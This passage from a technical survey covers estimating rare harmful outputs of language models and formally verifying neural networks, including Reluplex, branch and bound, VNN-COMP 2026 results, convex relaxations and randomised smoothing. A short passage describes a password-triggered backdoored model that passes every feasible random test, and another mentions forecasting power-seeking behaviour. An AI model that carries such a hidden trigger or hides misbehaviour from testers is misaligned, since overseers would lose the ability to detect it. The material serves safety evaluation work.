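Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict the emergence of several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, at up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. If a thousand is the limit, a forecast for a billion queries would still need a million test prompts. The test prompts must also come from the same source as the real ones. If a few odd prompts produce the behaviour through a mechanism that no test prompt activates, the fitted line will not reflect them. The probabilities can also be hard to measure. A developer can calculate the probability of one exact string of text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, however small the result. But for a broad category such as "helps with a chemical weapon", the developer has to sample many answers to each prompt and judge them,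 so the sampling limit returns for prompts with very low probabilities.

Wu and Hilton studied a narrower version of the problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They wanted to estimate the probability that a random input from a given distribution produces an output with a precisely defined property. They note that n ordinary samples are nearly useless when that probability is far below 1/n, because the count will be zero whether the answer is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. They used small language models of one to four layers that always output their most likely next token, and chose target tokens that the models produced on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They ran the models on about four billion inputs to find the true rates, then limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs.

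One group of methods, *importance sampling*, searches for inputs that produce the target and then weights each one to correct for the search. If the search makes an input a thousand times more likely to come up than in normal use, each appearance counts as a thousandth. The correction is exact, so the estimate is right on average as long as the search can reach every kind of input that produces the target. In practice, a search may almost never reach some of these kinds, and then the estimate will usually be too low.

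The other group, *activation extrapolation*, can work without any example of an input that produces the target token. It runs the model on ordinary inputs, records the numbers inside it just before the output, fits a probability distribution to them, and uses that distribution to estimate how often they would produce the target token. One such method splits these numbers into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. It can therefore pair the first part from any run with the second part from any other, which turns 65,000 real runs into about four billion imaginary ones. Engineers relied on the same assumption when they multiplied the failure rates of three programs, and it fails here in the same way if the two parts tend to take extreme values together.

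Wu and Hilton found that both groups of methods beat ordinary sampling and that importance sampling did best. This is somewhat discouraging because importance sampling depends on search, and search may not find the failures that worry people most. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, hopes eventually to derive such estimates from an explanation of how a network's internals produce its outputs.

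A newer method breaks one very small probability into several larger ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies it to the same kind of problem, estimating how often a particular token will get the model's highest score, at probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. In the general technique, called multilevel splitting, a program runs the model on, say, 1,000 random inputs and keeps the 100 on which the target token came closest to getting the highest score. It makes small changes to these until it has 1,000 inputs that all come at least that close, then keeps the best 100 of those and repeats the process. If the target token gets the highest score only after eight rounds, its probability is about (1/10)⁸, or one in a hundred million. This takes thousands of runs, or tens of thousands counting all the small changes, whereas a tester would need 300 million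 runs in which the target token never got the highest score to show that its probability was no higher than this.

The 2026 paper also proposes a way to grade such estimates. An estimate of zero looks almost perfect by ordinary measures of error when the true value is one in 100,000, but someone who relied on it would miss a real danger. Overestimates cause false alarms and send auditors to the wrong place. The proposed scoring rules work across many orders of magnitude and are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

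Multilevel splitting works when inputs can get gradually closer to a failure. Suppose instead that someone has trained a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a certain twenty-character password. A prompt with nineteen of the characters right may look no closer to failure than one with none, so splitting has no basis for choosing which prompts to vary. The chance that a random prompt contains the password is one in 10³⁰ or less, so the model will also pass every random test that anyone has time to run.

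## Exact proofs about neural networks and their cost

Random testing doesn't use the model's weights, which the developer knows completely. For small networks, a program can use the weights to prove that no input in a given set produces a forbidden output. If an input in the set does produce one, the program can find it, even if the input is so rare that random testing would almost certainly miss it.

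An analyst gives a program called a *verifier* a network, a set of allowed inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The verifier either finds a counterexample, which is an allowed input that gives a forbidden output, or proves that there is none. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 early networks for ACAS Xu this way. One question was whether a network could ever advise "clear of conflict" with another aircraft directly ahead. The allowed inputs were the distances, angles and speeds that describe this situation, and the forbidden outputs were those that gave "clear of conflict" the best score.

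Many questions are about *local robustness*, meaning that a network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given input. For a picture of a stop sign, the allowed inputs might be all pictures in which no brightness value differs from the original by more than 1. The forbidden outputs are those in which another label scores higher than "stop sign".

### A patchwork of linear pieces

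Consider a network with one input x and two ReLUs:

output = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

If x is positive, the first unit is on, the second is off, and the output is x. If x is negative, the first unit is off, the second is on, and the output is −x. The network therefore computes the absolute value of x, and its graph has two straight pieces, one for each on-off pattern.

In any ReLU network, once we fix which units are on, the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The inputs that produce a given on/off pattern are those that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, one for each unit. A verifier can therefore check whether any of these inputs gives a forbidden output by solving a *linear program*, a set of linear equations and inequalities for which there are fast methods.

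A verifier could solve one linear program for every pattern, but the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network allow up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Most of these can never occur. Fifty straight lines divide a plane into at most 1,276 pieces, far fewer than 2⁵⁰, and a similar limit applies to the network's five inputs. A layer of 50 units can divide the input space into at most about 2.4 million pieces. If each of the six layers divides every existing piece up to that many ways, there are at most about 10³⁸ pieces, still too many to check one at a time.

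### Reluplex and branch and bound

Katz and colleagues wrote a verifier, Reluplex, that delays deciding whether each ReLU is on or off for as long as it can. It is based on the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs, which gives every variable a trial value and then repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex treats a ReLU's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function.

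Suppose we ask whether the small network above can output something between 0.5 and 1 when x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero. The network's output is then too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The outputs of the two units must add up to the network's output, so it also raises the first unit's output to 0.5. A ReLU with an input of zero can't output 0.5, so it raises that unit's input to 0.5, which forces x to be 0.5. The second unit then has an input of −0.5 and an output of zero, as it should. Every constraint now holds, so the answer is yes, with x = 0.5 as an example, and Reluplex found it without checking each on-off pattern separately.

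Sometimes Reluplex keeps repairing the same units without making progress. When it has repaired a unit five times, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off, and works on each separately. In each case it also calculates limits on the other variables. If the limits allow only positive inputs to another unit, that unit must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10 percent of the units, these limits often determined whether each of the rest was on or off.

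Reluplex was still slow. Proving one property of one network took 50 hours and 548,496 splits. Another search took 11 hours to find a counterexample, in which the network's output differed from the table it was meant to reproduce. Reluplex timed out on a third property, that the network never advises a strong turn when the aircraft are far apart vertically.

The time a proof took also depended on the set of inputs. At one test point, Katz and colleagues proved local robustness in 6 seconds when each input could move by 0.01, and in about four hours when each could move by 0.1. In five dimensions, a box ten times as wide has 100,000 times the volume, so the time grew much more slowly than the set. They could also check whether a small change *anywhere* in the input space could greatly change the output, but this requires two copies of the network side by side, and they managed it only for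 small networks.

The best current verifiers use a method called *branch and bound*. Suppose we want to prove that the small network never outputs 1.5 or more when x is between −1 and 1. The verifier first computes a quick bound by considering each unit separately. Each unit outputs between 0 and 1, so their sum is between 0 and 2. This over-approximation is too loose to exclude 1.5, so the verifier branches into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. Both cases exclude outputs of 1.5 or more, which completes the proof.

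On a larger network, the verifier splits again wherever the bounds are too loose and closes every case where they are tight enough. It can split on units or, if the network has only a few inputs, cut the range of an input in half. Real verifiers use much tighter bounds, mostly linear ones, which the next section explains. For a ReLU network the process always ends, because once the verifier has split on every unit, only linear programs remain. It ends sooner if the bounds become tight enough after fewer splits. In a network with 300 units, a verifier that closes a case after splitting on 20 of them doesn't have to check the patterns of the other 280 separately.

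### Why no method is likely to be fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argued that some ReLU networks will defeat any such method, because a network can encode a logical puzzle. Take the formula

(A or B) and (not A or not B)

which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. Let inputs a and b stand for A and B, with 1 for true and 0 for false. One unit checks each bracket:

u₁ = max(0, 1 − a − b)

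u₂ = max(0, a + b − 1)

The unit u₁ outputs 1 when "A or B" is false, meaning a and b are both 0, and u₂ outputs 1 when "not A or not B" is false, meaning a and b are both 1. Otherwise each outputs 0. The network's output, y₁ = 1 − u₁ − u₂, equals 1 exactly when both brackets are true. A verifier that can determine whether y₁ ever reaches 1 can therefore determine whether any values of A and B make the formula true.

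This has a loophole, because a network's inputs can be fractions. Suppose we add the brackets (A or not B) and (not A or B), with a unit for each. Nothing makes all four brackets true, yet a = b = ½ still gives an output of 1. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, close the loophole with another output:

y₂ = a − max(0, 2a − 1) + b − max(0, 2b − 1)

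The part that depends on a equals a when a is at most ½ and 1 − a when a is larger, so it is zero only when a is 0 or 1. The same holds for b. The verifier now has to find an input that gives both y₁ = 1 and y₂ = 0.

The same recipe works for any formula made of such brackets. Deciding whether such a formula can be true is an *NP-complete* problem. Anyone can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and such a method would also solve thousands of other hard problems quickly. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would be such a method, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

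The original proof of this result had a flaw. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, showed that the test Katz and colleagues used to force inputs close to 0 or 1 also lets through every number in between. They repaired the proof, and the theorem stands. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, a verifier can try every on-off pattern in time that grows only moderately with the size of the rest of the network.

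The theorem concerns the worst case as networks grow, and it does not show that any particular network is hard to verify. Even networks that encode logical formulas can be manageable. SAT ReLU, a benchmark for verifiers, contains 100 such formulas with up to 100 variables each. A formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four verifiers solved all 100 formulas, with a time limit averaging about 100 seconds per formula.

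Trained networks can also be hard to verify, even though nobody designed them to be. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers that their developer had trained to be provably robust. The competition's winning verifier still left 2,994 of 60,000 questions about their robustness unsettled after 1,000 seconds each.

How hard a network is to verify can even depend on how it is written down. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network so that it computes exactly the same function but is harder to verify. It targets units that stay on, or stay off, for all allowed inputs, and alters the network so that it has units that can switch. Since the network's behaviours don't change, their number can't explain the extra difficulty, which arises because the rewriting removes structure that the verifier uses.

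### Inputs of any length

A verifier can eventually settle any question of this kind about a ReLU network with a fixed number of inputs, but not always about a network that reads inputs of any length. A *recurrent* network reads its input piece by piece and carries some numbers from each step to the next. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that if these numbers can have unlimited digits, a recurrent network can carry out any computation that a computer can. Questions about what such a network will eventually do are therefore undecidable, as they are for programs.

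Similar results hold for the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, considered transformers that read a whole text and accept or reject it. They proved that no procedure can tell, for every transformer of the idealised kind theorists usually study, whether it accepts at least one text. Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, point out that a transformer with a scratchpad for intermediate steps can also carry out any computation.

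These results apply only to models with unlimited text, memory or precision. Real models have none of these, and the obstacle for them is the amount of computation required. GPT-2, for example, has a finite number of possible prompts, so with unlimited time one could settle any question about its next token by trying them all. Sälzer and colleagues found that their question becomes decidable if the transformer stores every number with a fixed number of digits. But in some cases it is then at least as hard as every problem in NEXPTIME, and mathematicians have proved that no method solves problems that hard quickly in every case.

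Undecidability also leaves room for success on particular cases. Jiang and colleagues studied C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs resemble what transformers can learn. One program, for example, checks whether the brackets in a text match by counting them. It is undecidable in general whether a C-RASP program accepts anything at all. Even so, Jiang and colleagues translated such programs into a form that existing model checkers can handle. For each of their test problems, they needed at most 300 seconds to find a program from examples and verify it. (These were short programs, and extracting one from a large trained transformer is a separate problem.)

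### What verifiers could do in 2026

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. In 2026 the main part had 3,373 questions, each with a time limit, and thirteen tools took part. The top four were:

| Verifier | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of questions solved | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
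| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |

Ladner and colleagues say that the best tools all combine linear bounds with branch and bound and run on graphics processors, which can work on many cases at once. α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, had also come first the year before. Only seven tools made it to the results that year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

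Vibecheck was new. Its developers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code to their instructions.

The 94 percent is not the share of all networks that verifiers can handle, because participants proposed the questions and chose the time limits. Nearly a third of the questions concerned small sentence classifiers with 128 hidden units, and the top two tools solved all of those. At the other extreme, for some traffic-sign classifiers with about a million parameters each, the tools found counterexamples to 36 of 45 robustness properties and proved none.

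The progress is clearest on ACAS Xu. The competition used the ten properties from 2017, testing four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 questions. Reluplex had taken days on some of these and failed to answer others. In 2026 the limit was 116 seconds per question, and three tools answered all 186. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample does not always mean danger. Katz and colleagues judged violations of one property acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The networks still had 300 ReLUs and up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, but the hardware was faster and verifiers had become much better at handling many patterns together.

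The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for this network, and Vibecheck proved 16. Each property concerned small changes to one picture. In some cases only one pixel could change, and in others all 150,528 brightness values could. When only one pixel can change, fewer of the network's units can switch on or off, so there are far fewer cases to consider. A *certificate*, the result of a successful verification, holds for one network, one property and one set of inputs, so the 18 certificates cover only small changes to 18 pictures.

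The verifiers did much worse on transformers, even tiny ones. The competition's two transformer image classifiers had two and three layers, and each had fewer than 80,000 parameters. (The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers and about 1,600 times as many parameters.) Of 200 robustness questions, in which each brightness value could change by 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. The set excluded the easiest questions, so the results look worse than they would on ordinary pictures. But transformers are also inherently harder to verify, because they multiply together numbers that depend on the input and so are not made of linear pieces. Splitting makes the bounds tighter but never produces a case that is exactly linear.

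### When the verifier is wrong

A tool called ACT reported that it had proved all 200 transformer properties in the competition. The results don't show whether this is a breakthrough or a bug, because hardly any of the questions have known counterexamples. The people who proposed the questions warn that this set may fail to expose an unsound verifier. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other questions.

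Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. Apart from the tools already mentioned, Ladner and colleagues counted 58 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from nnenum, 14 from SuperSimple, two from SobolBox and one from CORA. They also counted 955 from Agate, an unfinished tool whose author blames a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. General-purpose program verifiers are even less dependable on neural networks. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of neural network code. On average, 11 percent of the results were right, 3 percent were wrong and the rest were inconclusive.

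The competition subtracts 150 points for a wrong answer and gives 10 for a right one, but the penalty applies only if someone notices the mistake. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it. A reported proof can't be checked this way, so a mistake shows up only when another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, sometimes reports that a property holds because it searched selected inputs and found no violation. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound", and they look the same as proofs in a list of results.

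Developers therefore also test verifiers on questions whose answers they know in advance. SAT ReLU is useful for this because it's easy to write formulas with known answers. To write a formula that can be true, Manino and colleagues choose a solution first and then add only brackets that agree with it. To write one that cannot be true, they start with the contradiction "A and not A", then repeatedly replace a bracket such as (A) with the equivalent pair (A or B) and (A or not B) until the contradiction is hard to spot. SoundnessBench, another test set, uses networks with counterexamples that the usual search methods tend to miss. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on SoundnessBench, and α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the test set, made its only error there.

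Such tests can only sample a verifier's behaviour, so they have the same limits as other tests. It is better for the verifier to write out its proof in a form that a much simpler program can check. For the claim that the small network never outputs 1.5 or more, the proof would list two cases. If x is at least 0, the output equals x, and x is at most 1, so an output of 1.5 or more would require 1.5 ≤ 1. The other case is similar. The checker only has to confirm that the cases cover every allowed input and that the arithmetic in each one is right. It does not matter how the verifier found the cases, or whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

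These records can be long. The one for the property that took Reluplex 548,496 splits would contain about half a million cases to check. But the checker can be short enough for people to inspect line by line or prove correct. Katz and colleagues suggested proofs of this kind in 2017, and researchers have since built verifiers that produce them. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a long-term goal. Without a proof, anyone who relies on a verifier's claim that a property holds has to trust the verifier.

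## Proof by over-approximation, and what it costs

Branch and bound computes quick bounds on a network's output and splits the problem wherever they are too loose. On a large network there may be little time for splitting, so a proof depends mostly on how tight the first bounds are. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks are therefore usually sound but incomplete.

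The bounds come from abstract interpretation, the Cousots' method of running a program on descriptions of values. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) describes AI², a tool in which Timon Gehr and colleagues applied the method to image-recognition networks in 2018. The analyst first encloses the set of allowed inputs in a simple shape. The tool then passes this shape through the network one layer at a time. For each kind of layer, it has a rule that takes a shape containing every possible input to the layer and returns a shape containing every possible output. If the last shape contains no forbidden output, no allowed input can produce one.

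A rule is sound if it never loses a real output. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) states the condition as

f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a))

where a is the description of a shape, γ(a) is the set of points in it, f is the layer and f# is the rule. If every rule meets this condition, the last shape contains every real output of the whole network.

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each number in the network an *interval*, a lowest and a highest possible value. The quick bound on the earlier small network, y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), came from intervals. With x between −1 and 1, intervals only show that y is between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove that y is at most 1.5.

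The failure is a false alarm, because y never exceeds 1. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at once. The intervals allow this because they record the range of each unit but not that both units depend on x. Similarly, x − x is always 0, but if x is between 0 and 1, intervals only show that x − x is between −1 and 1. In a deep network, each layer starts from the loose bounds of the one before, so the errors can build up quickly.

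### Shapes that keep track of dependencies

A *zonotope* describes every number in the network as a constant plus multiples of some shared unknowns, each between −1 and 1. In the example, the only unknown at first is x. Multiplying by weights and adding cause no error, so x − x comes out as exactly 0. A ReLU that can be either on or off does cause error, because its graph has a bend. The zonotope encloses the graph between two parallel lines. For inputs from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, so we can write

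ReLU(x) = x/2 + 1/4 + e₁/4

ReLU(−x) = −x/2 + 1/4 + e₂/4

where e₁ and e₂ are new unknowns that stand for the errors. When we add the two lines, x cancels and leaves y = 1/2 + e₁/4 + e₂/4. This is between 0 and 1, which proves the property.

*Linear bounds* also enclose each ReLU between two lines, but the lines need not be parallel. The upper lines are (x + 1)/2 for ReLU(x) and (1 − x)/2 for ReLU(−x). These add up to 1 for every x, so y is at most 1. The lower line can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN starts from linear bounds and improves them by gradient ascent, a series of many small adjustments that each tighten the result.

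*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) describes how this works in a deeper network. The verifier starts from the output and replaces each unit in the last layer with one of its lines, which depends only on the layer before. It collects the terms, then repeats the process for each earlier layer until only the inputs are left. Terms can cancel at every step, as x did in the example.

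The best shape depends on the question:

| Method | Range for ReLU(x) alone | Range for y |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Intervals | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Zonotopes | −0.5 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Linear bounds | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

For the single ReLU, the zonotope is worse than the interval. Its lower line goes down to −0.5, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number.

Results on larger networks are just as mixed. Salman and colleagues say that linear bounds did better than zonotopes once developers stopped requiring the lines to be parallel. But *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the opposite for the second layer of GPT-2. With very small changes to the input, one kind of zonotope settled 47.9 percent of 480 questions about that layer, and linear bounds settled 0.2 percent. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), plain intervals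 did best in one test. The question was whether replacing words with synonyms could change how a recurrent language model classified a document. Intervals proved that it could not for 38.5 to 59 percent of documents, depending on the model, while a method based on linear bounds managed 9 to 48 percent. (It was not the tightest such method.)

### Refinement, and what a designer has to trade

When a proof fails, the verifier has to find out whether the alarm is false. It can run the real network on an input that looks suspicious in the abstraction. In the example, the intervals allow y to reach 2, perhaps when x is 1, but the network's output there is 1, so this is not a counterexample. The verifier then makes the abstraction more precise where it went wrong and tries again, a method called *counterexample-guided refinement*. Here the abstraction wrongly allowed both units to be on together.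 Both switch at x = 0, so splitting there, as branch and bound did, completes the proof.

A verifier can also cut the input range into pieces without working out where the error arose. If x runs from −p to q, intervals show that y is at most p + q, the width of the range, so narrower pieces give tighter bounds. This works well with one input but not with thousands. A small colour picture has 3,072 brightness values, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, or about 10⁹²⁵.

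Designers want a method that is sound, precise, fast and usable on every kind of network, but improving one of these usually makes another worse. Intervals need only two numbers per unit, so computing them takes little more work than running the network. A zonotope gains an unknown for every ReLU that can switch. After 10,000 such units, each value in the network may be a formula with more than 10,000 terms. Splitting makes the bounds more precise but multiplies the work.

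Making a method general also takes work, because every new kind of unit needs its own rule and a proof that the rule is sound. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, Gu, Singh and Singh (2025) used language models to propose these rules. A solver tries to prove each rule sound for every shape it might receive. If the proof fails, the model gets a counterexample and a score for how far the rule is from being sound, and it tries again. They obtained linear bounds for HardSigmoid, a unit made of three straight pieces, for which they knew of no existing sound rule of that kind. Nobody has to trust the language model, because the solver rejects any rule it can't prove sound.

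### What these shapes cannot prove

Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev have proved that, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a consistent requirement about those points that intervals cannot prove. The example gives some idea of why. A function that falls and then rises needs a falling part and a rising part, and intervals do not record that both depend on the same input.

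Zonotopes and linear bounds do better than boxes, but all three are limited by being *convex*, which means that a shape containing two points also contains the straight line between them. The smallest convex shape around the graph of a ReLU is a triangle. For an input x between −1 and 1, the triangle contains every output that is at least 0, at least x, and at most (x + 1)/2. Salman and colleagues asked how much verifiers would gain by using the whole triangle for every unit, which is the best any method can do if it encloses each ReLU separately.

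Salman and colleagues used more than 22 years of processor time to test this on networks that classify handwritten digits and small colour pictures. For each picture, a verifier proves that no change up to some size can alter the network's answer, and an attack program finds a larger change that does. The true limit lies between the two sizes. Using the whole triangle raised the proved size only slightly, and the attack's size was still 1.5 to 5 times as large. Part of this gap may come from the attack, which can miss the smallest harmful change. But where exact answers were available, using the whole triangle did not bring the proved size much closer to them either.

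Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, give a simple case in which triangles fail. The larger of two numbers x₁ and x₂ is

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

If both numbers are between 0 and 1, the result is at most 1. The triangle's upper line replaces the ReLU with (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The whole formula then becomes (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which equals 1.5 when both numbers are 1. Mao and colleagues cite a proof that triangles cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes this function.

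*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) overcomes this limit by considering each ReLU together with the numbers that feed into it. In the example, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at most 1 − x₂. Adding x₂ to both sides gives an upper bound of 1. Other methods consider several units together, because the output of one often restricts the values another can take.

Mao and colleagues proved that even these methods have a limit, which they call the "universal convex barrier". In one of their examples, a layer has two outputs, u₁ and u₂. Some inputs make them 2 and 0, others make them 0 and 2, but no input makes both 1. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|, which is at least 1 for every real input. But any convex shape that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) also contains (1, 1), halfway between them, where the formula gives 0. A verifier that encloses each layer in a convex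 shape therefore can't prove that the output is always above 0.

They proved that for any fixed method of this kind and any margin of error, some network makes the method wrong by more than that margin. Handling several layers together doesn't help unless the method handles the entire network at once. They also wrote all their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

One way round the barrier is to split the inputs into pieces on which the shapes stay convex. Mao and colleagues found that with the best layer-by-layer shapes, branch and bound never needs more pieces than it does with triangles, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. The other way is to rewrite the network. They proved that any ReLU network can be rewritten so that it computes the same function on the allowed inputs and the best layer-by-layer method gives exact bounds. Their construction isn't practical,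 because it needs the exact bounds first. But it shows that rewriting a network can make it easier to verify, as well as harder, which is what ReluSplitter uses rewriting for.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can take advantage of this by training networks to be easier to verify. In *certified training*, a program computes bounds that cover each training picture and all small changes to it, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case within those bounds. Salman and colleagues mention an exact verifier that was fast on networks trained with such bounds and much slower on ordinary ones.

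This costs accuracy. The six networks that Ladner and colleagues call state-of-the-art had these results on 10,000 test pictures each:

| Pictures | Largest change to each brightness value (of 255) | Network | Right on the original picture | Proved right for every change | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
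| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

CIFAR-10 is a set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes, such as cats and lorries. Networks trained in the ordinary way classify more than 95 percent of them correctly, but a developer who wants proofs about changes of up to 8 has to accept a network that misclassifies more than 40 percent of unaltered pictures, and gets a proof for only about a third of all pictures.

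The verifier's limits explain only part of the gap between the two accuracies. In the first row, the gap is 17.5 percentage points. Timeouts account for 6.58 of these, and the other 11 or so are pictures for which the verifier found a change that fools the network. At a change of 8, such pictures make up nearly the whole gap. A better verifier would help little there, because the network can't be proved robust on pictures where it can be fooled.

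It would help more with the wide network at a change of 2. This network is robust on between 60.28 and 74.61 percent of the pictures, depending on how the timeouts would have turned out. The range for the standard network is 66.04 to 72.62 percent, so nobody can tell from these results which of the two is more robust. Across all six networks, the 2,994 timeouts took 35 days of computing. Ladner and colleagues call verification a "major computational bottleneck" for further progress.

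### Certificates from random noise

*Randomised smoothing* makes many copies of an input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common answer. It needs no shapes and no access to the weights. If someone alters the input slightly, the distribution of noisy copies shifts by the same small distance and still largely overlaps the original one, so the probability of each answer can't change much, whatever the network does.

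Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out the exact limit in 2019. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the most common answer has a probability of at least p, where p is more than one half, then this answer stays the most common for every input within a distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the average that a normally distributed quantity stays below with probability p. The distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each brightness value.

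The system has to estimate p by sampling. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, p is at least 0.999 with 95 percent confidence, and R is at least 3.09σ. Three million copies would raise the bound on R only to 4.75σ. The certificate is probabilistic because the true p might be below its estimated bound. If it is not, the conclusion covers every input within the certified distance, including untested ones. Ordinary testing gives no such guarantee about a particular untested input. Smoothing can give one because the added noise makes the system's behaviour vary gradually, even if the network's own behaviour does not.

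Smoothing works on networks of any size, and Salman and colleagues place it outside the scope of their barrier. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They certified 71 percent of answers as correct for all changes within a distance of 0.5, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The distances aren't comparable with those in the CIFAR-10 results, so this result isn't necessarily better. A distance of 0.5, spread evenly over the more than 150,000 brightness values in a photograph, changes each value by less than half a step on a scale from 0 to 255.

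Changing every brightness value of a small CIFAR-10 picture by 2 steps is a distance of 0.43, and changing every value by 8 steps is a distance of 1.74. To cover the larger change with 3,000 copies, the noise would need a standard deviation of at least 0.56, more than half the range from black to white. Many pictures would be hard to recognise through that much noise. The system must also run the network thousands of times for each certified answer, and the certificate applies to the smoothed system, not the network alone.

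### Proving a network in parts

Another way to handle large networks is to divide the proof, as engineers have long done with other complicated systems. In *assume-guarantee* reasoning, they prove a guarantee about one part's output, then assume it when verifying the next part. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) says the main challenge is to find suitable assumptions and guarantees. A guarantee must be strong enough to support the proof about the next part, but one that is too strong may be false.

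Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, built a tool called CoVeNN that searches for guarantees automatically. In their example, two numbers pass from the first half of a small network to the second. A rough over-approximation puts them between −5 and 5 and between −10 and 10, which is too loose. Running the first half on sample inputs suggests −2 to 2 and −4 to 4, which is probably too narrow to hold for every input. The tool therefore tries ranges in between, −3 to 3 and −5 to 5. The verifier can't prove these, but its calculations do prove −4 to 4 and −7 to 7. With these ranges as the assumption, it can prove the property for the second half. (The samples only suggest which ranges to try, and the final proof covers every allowed input.)

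Dividing the network mainly saves memory. Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on 140 robustness properties of seven networks, using a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. On whole networks, NeuralSAT proved 14 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 11, and both ran out of memory or time on most of the rest. CoVeNN, using NeuralSAT on the separate parts, proved 95. Neither verifier could prove any of the 20 properties of the deepest network, which had 110 layers, but CoVeNN proved 13 by cutting the network into three parts.

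The method is less precise because it passes on only a range for each number, which loses the dependencies between the numbers, as intervals do. Without the search for better ranges, the tool proved only 45 properties. The tool also never reports a counterexample, so when it fails to prove a property, the user doesn't learn whether the property is false. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) uses the same kind of division to separate the proof about a network from the proof about the machine it controls.

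### From one input to every input

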